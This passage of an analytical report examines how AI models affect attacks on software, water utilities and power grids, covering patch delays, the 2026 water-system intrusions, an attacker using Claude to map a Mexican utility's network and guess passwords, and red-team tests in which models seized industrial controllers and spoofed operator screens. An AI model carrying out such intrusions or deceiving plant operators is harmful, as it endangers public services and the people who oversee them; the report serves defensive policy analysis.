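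About 34% of the flaws are still open. An industrial plant patches more slowly because it can seldom stop its equipment. If 30% of its machines never get the fix and the half-life is 180 days, only half of one half-life has passed, and the result is

0.2 + 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.71) ≈ 0.84.

With the same head start and discoveries, the office has fixed two thirds of its flaws, but the plant has fixed only about a sixth. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

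| Assumption | Office: flaws still open | Plant: flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 34% | 84% |
| Defenders find 95% of flaws, not 80% | 21% | 81% |
| Fixes take 14 days, not 60 | 27% | 77% |
| Lead time is 210 days, not 150 | 26% | 75% |
| The half-life is a third as long | 24% | 64% |

Finding more flaws, as a better AI model does, helps the office most. At the plant it makes hardly any difference, and installing fixes faster helps most. A lead of 210 days is optimistic but possible. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier on an index of several tests. Even a 210-day lead would leave three quarters of the plant's flaws open.

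The model assumes that somebody eventually writes a fix for every flaw that defenders find, so it probably underestimates how many flaws stay open. In Anthropic's open-source programme, maintainers are known to have fixed at most 39% of the early reports. If only 40% of the flaws that defenders find ever get a fix, the effective value of *c* falls from 0.8 to 0.32, and the office still has 73% of its flaws open. Serious flaws in popular programs get fixed sooner, so 73% is probably too high for the flaws that matter most.

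The model also leaves out how a published fix helps attackers before day *L*. With a half-life of 30 days, about 96% of the office's machines still lack a fix two days after it comes out, which is as long as GLM-5.3 needed for Firefox. Under the same assumptions, 29% of machines would still have been open to EternalBlue when WannaCry struck and 13% when NotPetya did, and 13% is enough for a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

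### Fewer flaws, nearly as many break-ins

Halving the number of open flaws may not halve the number of break-ins, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a company has 50 possible routes into its network and each has an independent 5% chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%.

If hardening halves the chance for each route to 2.5%, an attacker who tries them all still gets in

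1 − 0.975<sup>50</sup> ≈ 72%

of the time. To bring the chance down to 50%, the company would have to reduce each route's chance to about 1.4%. So the early repairs bring only modest protection, and most of the benefit comes from the later ones.

Real routes are not independent, because a company that leaves one server unpatched has often left others unpatched too. Some companies are therefore much safer than these figures suggest, and others are almost certain to be open to attack. Getting in is also only the start of an intrusion, and an attacker who has to try dozens of routes is easier to notice. Monitoring and limits on what an intruder can reach do not depend on any particular patch, so they are especially useful when patches are late. Anthropic gave network defenders similar advice in its May update.

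### Whether flaws run out

Mozilla's hope of defeating attackers for good depends on flaws running out. The theoretical case for that hope predates the AI models that made it seem practical. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled attackers and defenders both investing more in finding unknown software flaws. They found that the increase helps attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

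A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 50 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. The number that attackers know about and defenders have missed is, on average,

50 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

As both sides' tools improve, the program becomes more dangerous until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers have 4.5 usable ones. That number rises to 12.5 at 50%, then falls to 4.5 at 90% and 0.5 at 99%.

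Before AI, most software was probably at the low end of this range. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes an economic model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris in which attackers and defenders found the same flaws 9% of the time in young software and only 0.8% of the time in mature software. At the lower rate of overlap, defenders rarely fixed a flaw that attackers had also found. Moussouris argued that better tools for finding flaws would deplete attackers' stockpiles much faster than paying people to report single flaws. If attackers and defenders now use similar AI models, the overlap should be much larger.

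The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI tools can find all of a program's flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl after other AI tools had searched it, which is what we would expect if few flaws remained. Mozilla also reported that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the model found, and expects this to remain true because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they can understand. But GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox that Mythos Preview and other models had missed. Mozilla may still be right that the number of flaws is finite, but the earlier searches had not found them all.

 

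In April, Mozilla reported that it had seen no category or complexity of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. A model that can find every kind of flaw can still miss many individual ones. Each stronger model may therefore find flaws that earlier models missed in the same code, which would give an advantage to whoever gets it first. This is a reason to give defenders early access to every new generation, not only the one that caused the alarm.

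Developers also add code every week, and some of it contains new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, cites an earlier prediction that AI will create "a larger number of more complex products to defend". But developers can run the same models on new code before releasing it, so fewer flaws should reach users. Lambert expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to level off, but only after a long time.

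*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attackers and defenders both need to find vulnerabilities, but only defenders benefit from rewriting code to remove them or moving it to a memory-safe language. Xiao and colleagues recommend such rewriting because it removes whole classes of flaws, which leaves fewer patches for attackers to study. Mozilla has done more of this than most, but says it cannot stop all other work to replace decades of older code. AI could make the rewriting much cheaper, although people would still have to test the result.

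The 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, gives a little more evidence. Seven computer systems attacked each other's programs and repaired their own without human help. Installing a repair took a program out of service for a round, and opponents could examine the repaired version. A system that patched too often lost points, so it had to weigh the danger of a flaw against the drawbacks of fixing it, much as a hospital or a factory does.

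DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, had competitors find and fix flaws rather than attack each other. The finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. This shows that AI can write many repairs without waiting for a person, and models have improved a lot since. But neither contest included the delays that occur when an overworked volunteer has to review a repair or a customer puts off installing it for six months. Those delays account for most of the open flaws in the plant example, and a better model does little to shorten them.

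## Why power and water systems are slower to harden

In the example above, an industrial plant still had 84% of its flaws unfixed when attackers got the tool, mainly because it patched slowly. Real waterworks and power stations also patch slowly, and they have weaknesses that no patch can remove. Attackers have used those weaknesses in most of the known cases.

### What is different about the equipment

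A pumping station usually depends on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads its sensors many times a second, runs a stored program and sets its outputs. At a water tower, the program might start a pump when the level falls below three metres and stop it at five. Engineers often write these programs in ladder logic, a notation that looks like a wiring diagram. Control room staff monitor and command the controllers through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software.

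Updating a controller usually means restarting it, which stops whatever it runs. A waterworks with a spare pump can do that at night, but a power station may have to wait months for its next planned shutdown. Looking for flaws is also risky. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could interrupt the service. An operator therefore can't safely let a model attack the controller that supplies a town all day, as Mozilla could with copies of Firefox.

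Utilities keep this equipment for decades, often longer than its manufacturer supports it. Once support ends, the manufacturer issues no more patches, so any new flaw stays open until the utility replaces the device. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, advise utilities to forecast a year ahead which devices will lose support and to isolate any they can't replace in time.

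Many controllers also carry out any correctly formed command, whoever sends it. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common in industry, has no way to check who sent a command. Its designers assumed that anyone who could send one was already inside the plant. Even if an AI model found and fixed every coding error in a controller, the controller would still open a valve for an intruder.

Most American water systems are also very small. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026), in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, count about 450 large systems, 4,500 medium ones and 45,000 small ones, which serve 3,300 people or fewer and make up 90% of the total. The small systems, many of which have no security staff, rely on remote access because it saves labour. Hammer, who reviewed the official record of attacks on utilities, writes that it lets two people run a plant that used to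 need six. Removing remote access may therefore mean hiring people or driving to every pump.

Neglecting security could even be a reasonable choice for such a utility. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, the paper on organisations that lag behind in security, argues that many of them have counted on attackers not bothering with them. Put simply, an attack is worthwhile only if

*p* × *V* > *C*,

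where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to the attacker and *C* is the cost in time and skill. A village waterworks has little worth stealing, so *V* is small and even a modest *C* kept most criminals away. AI lowers *C*, and the paper expects more attackers to reach these organisations, more often. The argument fits criminals better than hostile governments, for whom disrupting a village may be worth more than its money. *C* was also close to zero already wherever a controller was on the internet with its factory password.

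### Six parts of readiness

A utility can be strong in one respect and very weak in another, so an overall grade is not very informative. The table divides readiness into six parts that an operator could measure with existing technology.

| Part | What to measure | Improvement that needs no patch |
|---|---|---|
| Internet exposure | Controllers and modems that outsiders can reach | Disconnect them or put them behind a secure gateway |
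| Passwords | Share of devices with a default, shared or missing password | Set a unique password on each device and close old accounts |
| Separation | Routes from the office network to the controllers | Accept connections only from named engineering computers |
| Monitoring | Time taken to notice an unauthorised change | Send an alert for commands outside maintenance hours |
| Manual operation | How long staff can run the service by hand | Hold regular drills |
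| Spare parts and backups | Time taken to replace or reload a controller | Keep spares and a clean copy of each program |

The first three affect whether an intruder gets in, and the last two affect how long the damage lasts. Spare parts can matter even when the intrusion is simple. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who pinned open the valves of a refrigeration system, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. The replacements did not match the originals, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

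The best-known statistic about American utilities measures none of the six directly. EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2024) reported that over 70% of the water systems inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of a section of the Safe Drinking Water Act that calls for a risk assessment and an emergency plan. A system can violate that section by leaving parts out of either document, so the figure is not the share of systems with bad passwords, as people often assume. Inspectors found unchanged default passwords, single logins shared by a whole staff and working accounts of former employees only at "some" systems.

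The requirement also applies only to systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the EPA's figure leaves out the smallest 90%. Those systems are probably less prepared, since they have less money and fewer staff. Kramer and colleagues say about 80% of all US water systems lack basic security, but their source is a senator's press release. The EPA's figure is stronger evidence, but it shows only that most of the larger systems the agency inspected had not properly planned for an attack.

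### Attacks on utilities, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, began to show an anti-Israel message. Its maker, Unitronics, is an Israeli company. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) blamed poor password security and exposure to the internet, and told utilities to stop using the factory password, "1111". According to Hammer, staff took the controller offline and ran the station, which supplies two townships, by hand.

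The same group, which several governments linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 devices in the United States by January 2024, 34 of them in water systems. The FBI's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), updated a year later, describes how the attackers shut operators out by replacing each controller's program with one that had no inputs or outputs, so the device did nothing. They also renamed the device, changed its network port and set its software to an older version that the engineers' computers could not connect to. The attackers did not need AI or a previously unknown flaw, because the devices had a default password or none.

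A second attack in January 2024 did have a physical effect. Hammer reports that intruders guessed the password to a control screen that an outside company ran for the town of Muleshoe, Texas. A storage tank then overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes.

The 2026 attacks were more widespread. From 27 July, water utilities in at least seven states reported to the FBI that someone had tampered with their internet-connected controllers, all MicroLogix 1100 or 1400 models made by the American company Rockwell Automation. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. More than 30 of the targeted systems were in Minnesota, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By October, Kramer and colleagues put the number of states at 12.

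Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported that the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual control. Attacks also did less harm when the controller only monitored a tank than when it ran a pump.

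CISA added that the attackers hit utilities of all sizes and reached some through unrecorded cellular modems that contractors or staff had installed. Careful utilities could therefore be exposed without knowing it. The FBI and EPA also noticed that contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, which may have let the attackers reuse one method.

US agencies warned these utilities in time to act. Their joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), came out on 7 April, 111 days before the first July reports. Glasswing's first partners had 143 days, which is not much longer, and disconnecting a controller takes far less time than repairing Firefox. More time would probably have made little difference to a utility that did not know about its modem or had nobody to remove it.

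Nobody has publicly attributed the water attacks to AI. Iran was suspected, but Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities* reported that the United States had not yet verified Iran's involvement.

Around the same time, a British power plant shut down for four days. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had broken in and that the wider power supply was unaffected. An analyst at Nozomi Networks, a security company, had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind both the British and American incidents. The devices they reached were still unknown in August, so we cannot tell which part of the plant's readiness failed. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes the site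 as a gas-turbine plant and reports that no one had publicly linked this attack to AI either.

### What AI has added so far

The clearest official evidence of AI in attacks on controllers is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint warning that the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued in August 2026. The attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed Siemens controllers, then had AI write scripts to read and change the controllers' memory and programs. The scripts used snap7, a free software library for communicating with these devices, and were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. Some of the controllers had outdated software, and others had default or barely configured logins.

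The agencies reported no loss of service. They judged that the attackers were studying American sites and preparing to disrupt them later. Because snap7 is public, a competent engineer could have written similar scripts without AI, but the agencies thought AI had greatly reduced the time and expertise required. The targeted device models include safety controllers, which shut a process down before it becomes dangerous.

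This Siemens campaign was separate from the July attacks on water systems, in which the FBI had seen tampering only on Rockwell controllers. Sabin's August article conflates the two when it says the targeted device played a key role in the water attacks. The Siemens campaign shows that attackers are using AI to prepare, while the water attacks show how much disruption is possible without any known use of it.

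A better-documented case comes from Mexico, where the attacker behind the campaign against government organisations described earlier also broke into the office network of the water utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs what happened next from more than 350 files, most of them scripts written by AI. The attacker, who had shown no interest in industrial equipment, asked Claude to explore the network. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the control systems and identified it as important without being told. It also found that a single password protected the server. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically.

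None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The attacker had breached the utility's office network, but a password that was not on the list protected the water supply. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends more of it, so it has a financial interest in its advice. But it does not seem to be trying only to frighten customers, because it also wrote that it had not seen AI carry out autonomous attacks on infrastructure and that current models provided no new industrial capabilities.

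A laboratory test suggests what could have happened if the password had been weak. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, built a mock factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices. It gave leading AI models the network's boundaries but no documents or guidance about the equipment. The models achieved all eight goals the firm had set, and in one run a model was acting among the controllers just over 16 minutes after breaching the perimeter. In the last test, after pausing for a person's approval as the rules required, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it.

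The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. One found a SCADA gateway that was already logged in to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified, and could command them all. It also reported that it could "make the operator screens lie". Some protections worked for a while. One controller rejected a stop command at first, and in another run a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. But the models often found another method. Mythos Preview had earlier had mixed results on AISI's simulated industrial network, so the models' complete success in Booz Allen's test may partly reflect how many default passwords its mock factory contained.

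Frenos, which sells security for industrial systems, tested planning separately from execution. It gave ten unnamed models information about a target, the access they already had, the actions available and a goal, and then checked in a simulation whether each model's plan would reach the goal. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives the success rates:

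| Models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

These figures come from 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, or about 250 per model if Frenos divided them evenly. With so few attempts, the differences among the top three could be chance, but the drop from 89.5% to 36.2% is too large for that. Downloadable models were much further behind in this test than GLM-5.3 was in writing exploits. That may give utilities more time, but the models aren't named, so readers can't tell whether GLM-5.3 was among them or whether some models scored badly because they refused the task.

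A 90% success rate in planning also does not mean that 90% of attacks on a waterworks would succeed. Frenos gave the models information that an intruder would have to discover. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and that Frenos did not claim they could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. But Frenos used fairly simple supporting software, and its co-founder told Sabin that better software might have improved the scores.

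These cases suggest that AI helps attackers mainly by supplying knowledge they lack. The Monterrey attacker had no apparent knowledge of industrial systems, and the models in Booz Allen's test worked out unfamiliar equipment on their own. Obscurity used to give small utilities some protection, because an intruder might not have recognised a pump controller or known how to command it. Dragos' chief executive made a similar point at a press briefing in November, reported in HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*. He said that until about 2021, infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to design each destructive attack from scratch.

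### Help for 50,000 water systems

The US government's main response to the new models was an executive order of 2 June 2026. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, federal agencies and AI companies to patch flaws together, and told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to identify the most urgent threats and tell defenders how to deal with them.

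Gold Eagle could help a large power company, which has engineers to act on its advice, but it is less useful to a village waterworks that already had months of official advice to disconnect its controllers. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned power utilities, runs a federally funded programme closer to what small operators need. It assesses the office and industrial systems of utilities that volunteer, but those that volunteer are probably not the most neglected.

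If all of OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy went to American water systems, each would get about $20,000 for six months, but they share it with many other kinds of organisation. The subsidy also pays for AI models and services, whereas the July victims mostly needed someone to find a modem and change a password. A model could write clear instructions for that job or check a list of devices for known problems, but someone still has to go to the pump house to do the work.

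Anthropic began its own critical infrastructure effort in October, and Dragos, the consulting firm Accenture and the security training organisation SANS Institute have set up a foundation to strengthen US utilities' defences. Sabin counts these among several recent attempts to lower costs and provide resources. The foundation's founders know industrial systems well, unlike most AI companies. Its value to small utilities will depend on how many it can reach in person, since training materials are of little use to an operator with no time to read them.

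A pilot project in Texas, run with private security companies, helps more directly by finding and fixing water systems' weaknesses for free. Kramer and colleagues think it is well intentioned but does not address the underlying causes. They also describe a Senate bill that would set security standards based on a system's size and spend $600 million a year on water security. That is about $12,000 a year for each water system, or about $120,000 each if the money went only to the roughly 5,000 large and medium systems, which would be enough to pay for a specialist.

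Rules would probably improve security more than voluntary schemes, and there is some evidence for this from the power industry. Dragos' chief executive says the United States raised the general level of security by requiring electricity companies to protect their industrial systems and letting them recover the cost through customers' bills. Dragos benefits when companies must buy protection, but the claim is plausible because the companies had both a duty to act and a way to fund it. The rules mainly cover large power stations and high-voltage lines, so small local distributors have fewer duties.

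Water utilities have no equivalent. In 2023 the EPA tried to bring cybersecurity under its existing rules, but withdrew the measure after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The agency can still require larger systems to write assessments and plans, and it can act in an emergency. Small towns would also find it hard to pay for a security programme through water bills, because so few households share the fixed costs.

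### Repairs that need no patch

The most useful repairs at a small utility are often the simplest. Taking a controller off the public internet would have blocked the route that attackers used in 2023 and again in July 2026. Staff who need remote access can connect through a gateway that checks their identity, even when the controller cannot. In Monterrey, where the attacker was already inside the office network, the outcome depended on the password.

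Some controllers also have a physical key switch. In the "run" position, it blocks changes to the program, and nobody can turn it remotely. The FBI and EPA recommend leaving it there except during updates, but they tell operators to check the program first, because the switch will also lock in any changes an intruder has already made. An engineer must then visit the site for every legitimate change. The switch may not stop an intruder from sending ordinary commands, so it can supplement a gateway but not replace one.

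A rough calculation suggests that the country could afford to do this work everywhere. Suppose a technician needs five days to find and secure the controllers of an average water system and works 230 days a year. Covering 50,000 systems would take

50,000 × 5 / 230 ≈ 1,100 technicians

for one year. At $150,000 each, including travel, the cost would be about $165 million, or just over a quarter of what the Senate bill proposes to spend annually. The inputs are guesses, and the total leaves out new equipment and the repeat visits needed when somebody installs another modem. Finding 1,100 people who understand both security and water pumps may be harder than finding the money.

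Contractors could make this much quicker. A company that has set up the same network for 40 utilities already knows where most of the modems are and can apply the same repair to all of them. That similarity between networks may also have helped the July attackers repeat their method. A utility could require this work in its next maintenance contract, without waiting for a new law or a better AI model.

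## From a break-in to a lasting outage

To cause a lasting outage, an intruder has to reach the control network, understand the process it runs, cause a harmful effect, defeat the equipment that limits damage, and keep staff from restoring service. Gaining control of a pump or a circuit breaker does not by itself cut off anyone's water or power. AI speeds up the early steps much more than the last one.

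### Five steps after the break-in

The best-documented examples come from Ukraine, where hackers cut off electricity in December 2015 and again in December 2016. Western governments identified the hackers as Russian military officers.

Before the 2015 attack, the hackers emailed infected documents to staff at three regional power distributors, stole passwords and spent months inside the networks. AI could greatly shorten that stage. In the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility, the attacker used AI models to write and refine a 17,000-line program for collecting passwords and moving between machines, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. But the program didn't get the attacker past the password on the gateway to the control systems.

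Once inside, an attacker has to learn which commands matter. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Dragos has seen several groups mapping the control loops that link a plant's sensors to its valves and pumps, and stealing configuration files and alarm data. Robert Lee, Dragos' chief executive, says attackers can now have language models read equipment manuals and study past accidents, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which summarised a Financial Times article. A model can do much of the reading, but it can't supply a physical replica to test an attack on, and Stuxnet's makers needed one of Iran's centrifuge systems as well as years of preparation. AI is good at writing software exploits partly because it can run a program thousands of times and observe the results. Nobody can do that with a working power station, and the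 manuals don't show what engineers have changed since installation.

Sending a harmful command is often the easiest step, because many controllers accept commands from any sender. AI models can also recover from their mistakes. Help Net Security reports that in Booz Allen Hamilton's mock factory, a model edited the wrong version of the operators' display, detected that nothing had changed, found the right version and took over the control room's screens. But a harmful command doesn't always cause an outage. Grid operators plan for the loss of any single major component, so opening one breaker on a high-voltage line may not affect customers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the 2015 attackers avoided this problem by choosing substations that lower the voltage for local distribution. Customers served by these substations often have no other source of power.

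Breaking equipment would cause a longer outage than opening a breaker, but protective relays exist to prevent such damage. In a 2007 US government test called Aurora, engineers turned off a large generator's protection, then wrecked the generator by repeatedly disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it out of step. The hackers who attacked Kyiv in 2016 tried to disable a substation's relays, apparently so that the lines would have no protection when staff switched them back on. The attempt failed because of a programming mistake in their software. A current AI model would probably have caught that mistake, so AI could make a real difference here. One of Booz Allen's models found a relay that kept sending the same unanswered request and worked out how to impersonate the device the relay was trying to reach. That might have let the model take control under the right conditions.

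Recovery is the step that depends least on software. In 2015 the hackers wiped computers, overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations and flooded a call centre with calls. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, although the distributors had to run parts of their networks manually for much longer. The 2016 attack also included destructive components meant to complicate recovery, according to SecurityBrief US, but that outage lasted only about an hour. A model could wipe more computers, falsify what operators see and attack again as they reconnect, but it can't stop technicians from entering a substation and closing the breakers by hand.

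### What $100 billion of damage would take

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026) that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is nearly a third of the US population. GovAI calculates that such an outage would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

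The Ukrainian attack of 2015 allows a rough check. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts it at over 200,000 people for several hours, and the usual, more exact figure is 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The two totals are

225,000 × 6 = 1.35 million customer-hours

100,000,000 × 168 ≈ 16.8 billion person-hours,

and the second is about 12,400 times the first. This compares people with customers, and one customer is usually a household or a business. At 2.5 people per customer, the ratio would be about 5,000. But many customers got their power back before the six hours were up, which raises it again. GovAI's four orders of magnitude looks about right.

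GovAI's cost estimate of $100 billion is also plausible. Spread over 16.8 billion person-hours, it comes to about $6 per person per hour. The US economy produces roughly $10 per resident per hour, averaged over day and night, so the estimate implies that a blackout destroys about 60% of the output of the area it covers. SecurityWeek describes a much costlier scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, in which attackers damage 50 generators and cut off power to 93 million people. The estimates for that scenario range from $243 billion to over $1 trillion, include indirect losses over several years, and assume that many customers wait weeks for power.

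GovAI examined two ways an attack could cause $100 billion in harm. In the first, attackers physically damage critical equipment. They have to get past the protection at each site and do the damage before operators disconnect the machines. If they succeed, they don't need to do anything more to prolong the outage, because large transformers can take years to replace.

In the second, the attackers trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. A grid must match supply to demand at every moment. When several power stations drop out, the remaining generators slow down, and relays disconnect equipment to save it from damage. Each disconnection puts more strain on the rest of the grid, and a whole region may go dark without the attackers having to hit everything in it. But because the relays protect the equipment, operators can usually restore most of the power within a day or two. To stretch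 the blackout to a week, the attackers would have to keep disrupting the restart while engineers across the region are looking for them.

The layout of the US grid also limits how far a cascade can spread. More than 7,000 power plants feed three largely independent grids, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, so a collapse in one should not normally spread to the others. Stockton (2026), in *Weathering the Storm*, proposes "strategic power islanding" against cascading blackouts. Islanding means splitting a grid into areas that can each run alone, so that a failure in one does not bring down the others.

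Neither route has a single technical bottleneck that AI might remove. GovAI concluded that the main constraint is operational, because the attackers would have to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

GovAI therefore advises against using the $100 billion attack as the trigger for costly safeguards designed around that scenario. A model that let less skilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose worse dangers in other fields too, so a developer that waited for that ability to appear would act too late. To GovAI, attacks causing $10 billion of damage seem qualitatively easier and may make a better threshold.

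Past outages support the distinction. At $6 per person-hour, an outage reaches $10 billion if 100 million people lose power for 17 hours, or 10 million for a week. The blackout of August 2003, which began with overgrown trees and a software failure, cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. So an accident has already come close to the lower threshold, while nothing on the American grid has come near the higher one. Batteries International reports a model in which an attack would fall between the two. Compromising about 1,500 battery units in Texas, or 5.4% of the fleet, might black out 30 million people and cost $12 billion to $65 billion. The estimate comes from Centrii, which assesses cyber risk for energy operators and so has a reason to emphasise the danger.

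All these figures depend on models of the grid, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University warn that much published work uses artificial or outdated grid layouts, with conflicting results. They also warn that most studies assume normal conditions, although weaknesses often appear when a grid is under stress. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) models a cyberattack and a heatwave in New York State. Either one alone left little or no demand unmet, but together they left 2.4 gigawatts unmet, and doubling the attacker's resources raised this to 21.8 gigawatts. Harm can therefore grow much faster than the attacker's effort once the grid has no spare capacity. The doubled attack still cost the state's economy only $21 million, almost 5,000 times less than GovAI's scenario.

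### Whether AI removes the constraint

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber operations, points out that defenders have to protect everything they own, while an attacker can choose any part of it to attack. An attacker trying to cause a national blackout loses some of that advantage, because they have to succeed in many places at once.

Suppose the attack needs 50 sites. An attacker who tries exactly 50, with a 90% chance at each, takes all of them only

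0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.5%

of the time. But an attacker who tries 100 sites, with only a 60% chance at each, takes at least 50 about 98% of the time. Being able to make many extra attempts matters more than being very good at each one, and AI makes extra attempts cheap. The calculation assumes that any 50 of the sites will do and that the attempts are independent, both of which favour the attacker.

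*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points, broke into networks, stole data and wrote ransom notes. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the supply of skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that frontier AI is removing that limit. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents coordinated with one another.

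This evidence conflicts with GovAI's conclusion less than it seems. The 17 organisations didn't have to be breached on the same day, and the Hugging Face agents were all working on one company. Substations and power plants also vary more in equipment and layout than office networks do.

Secrecy is another difficulty. Suppose an attacker has footholds at 100 sites, and defenders have a 0.1% chance of discovering any given one on any given day. The chance that all of them stay hidden for 30 days is

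0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 5%.

The discovery of one foothold can lead to a national warning, after which other utilities start looking. If the attacker needs the footholds for only a day, the chance of staying undetected is about 90%. Speed can therefore make up for poor stealth. This matters because Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly any better than its predecessor at evading defenders. But an attacker who does everything in a day can't rehearse or wait for a heatwave.

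Giving many people the tool is, by itself, much more likely to cause frequent local outages than a national one. If 100 unconnected groups each knocked out one utility on a random day of the year, there would be one outage every three or four days on average, and 50 on the same day would practically never happen. A war might prompt many of them to act at once, but they would still have no common plan. The danger of a national blackout comes from an organisation that can direct many agents and knows how grids work.

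### Who would want a long blackout

The strongest states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack. GovAI thinks the prospect of retaliation or escalation keeps them from doing so outside an active conflict, so it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

A state might want a smaller attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attacker who wants to have an attack ready for a future crisis that would cost billions of dollars and damage public confidence without making retaliation certain. In its scenario of an attack on a large utility, about a million customers lose power.

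Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace. As long as only a few states can attack a grid on a large scale, the list of suspects is short. If many groups could do it, a state could more easily hide among them or blame one of them. So a widely available tool could make states more dangerous even if it gave them no new ability.

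Criminals usually want to be paid. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that organised groups have little interest in physical harm because hurting people is bad for business. A gang that demands a ransom also needs to be able to restore the service, so it has a reason not to destroy a transformer. But criminals can stop essential services without meaning to cause a disaster. Ransomware has halted fuel pipelines and health services, and Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 because of a ransomware campaign against its government. More attacks by less careful criminals will probably cause more such outages.

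Small groups that want destruction may worry less about retaliation than states do, as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues. They have had the motive without the skill, so they stand to gain the most from AI. Yet they already have simpler methods. In December 2022 somebody with a rifle disabled transformers in Moore County, North Carolina, and left tens of thousands of customers without power for days, according to Developments Today's *War-Gaming the Grid's Worst Day*. The usual count is about 45,000 customers, with the last reconnected after roughly four days. By the same generous method as for Ukraine, that is

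45,000 × 96 ≈ 4.3 million customer-hours,

or about three times the total for the most famous grid hack in history. What AI could add for such a group is distance. A gunman must go to each substation and risk arrest, but a hacker can attack from another country and try again the next day.

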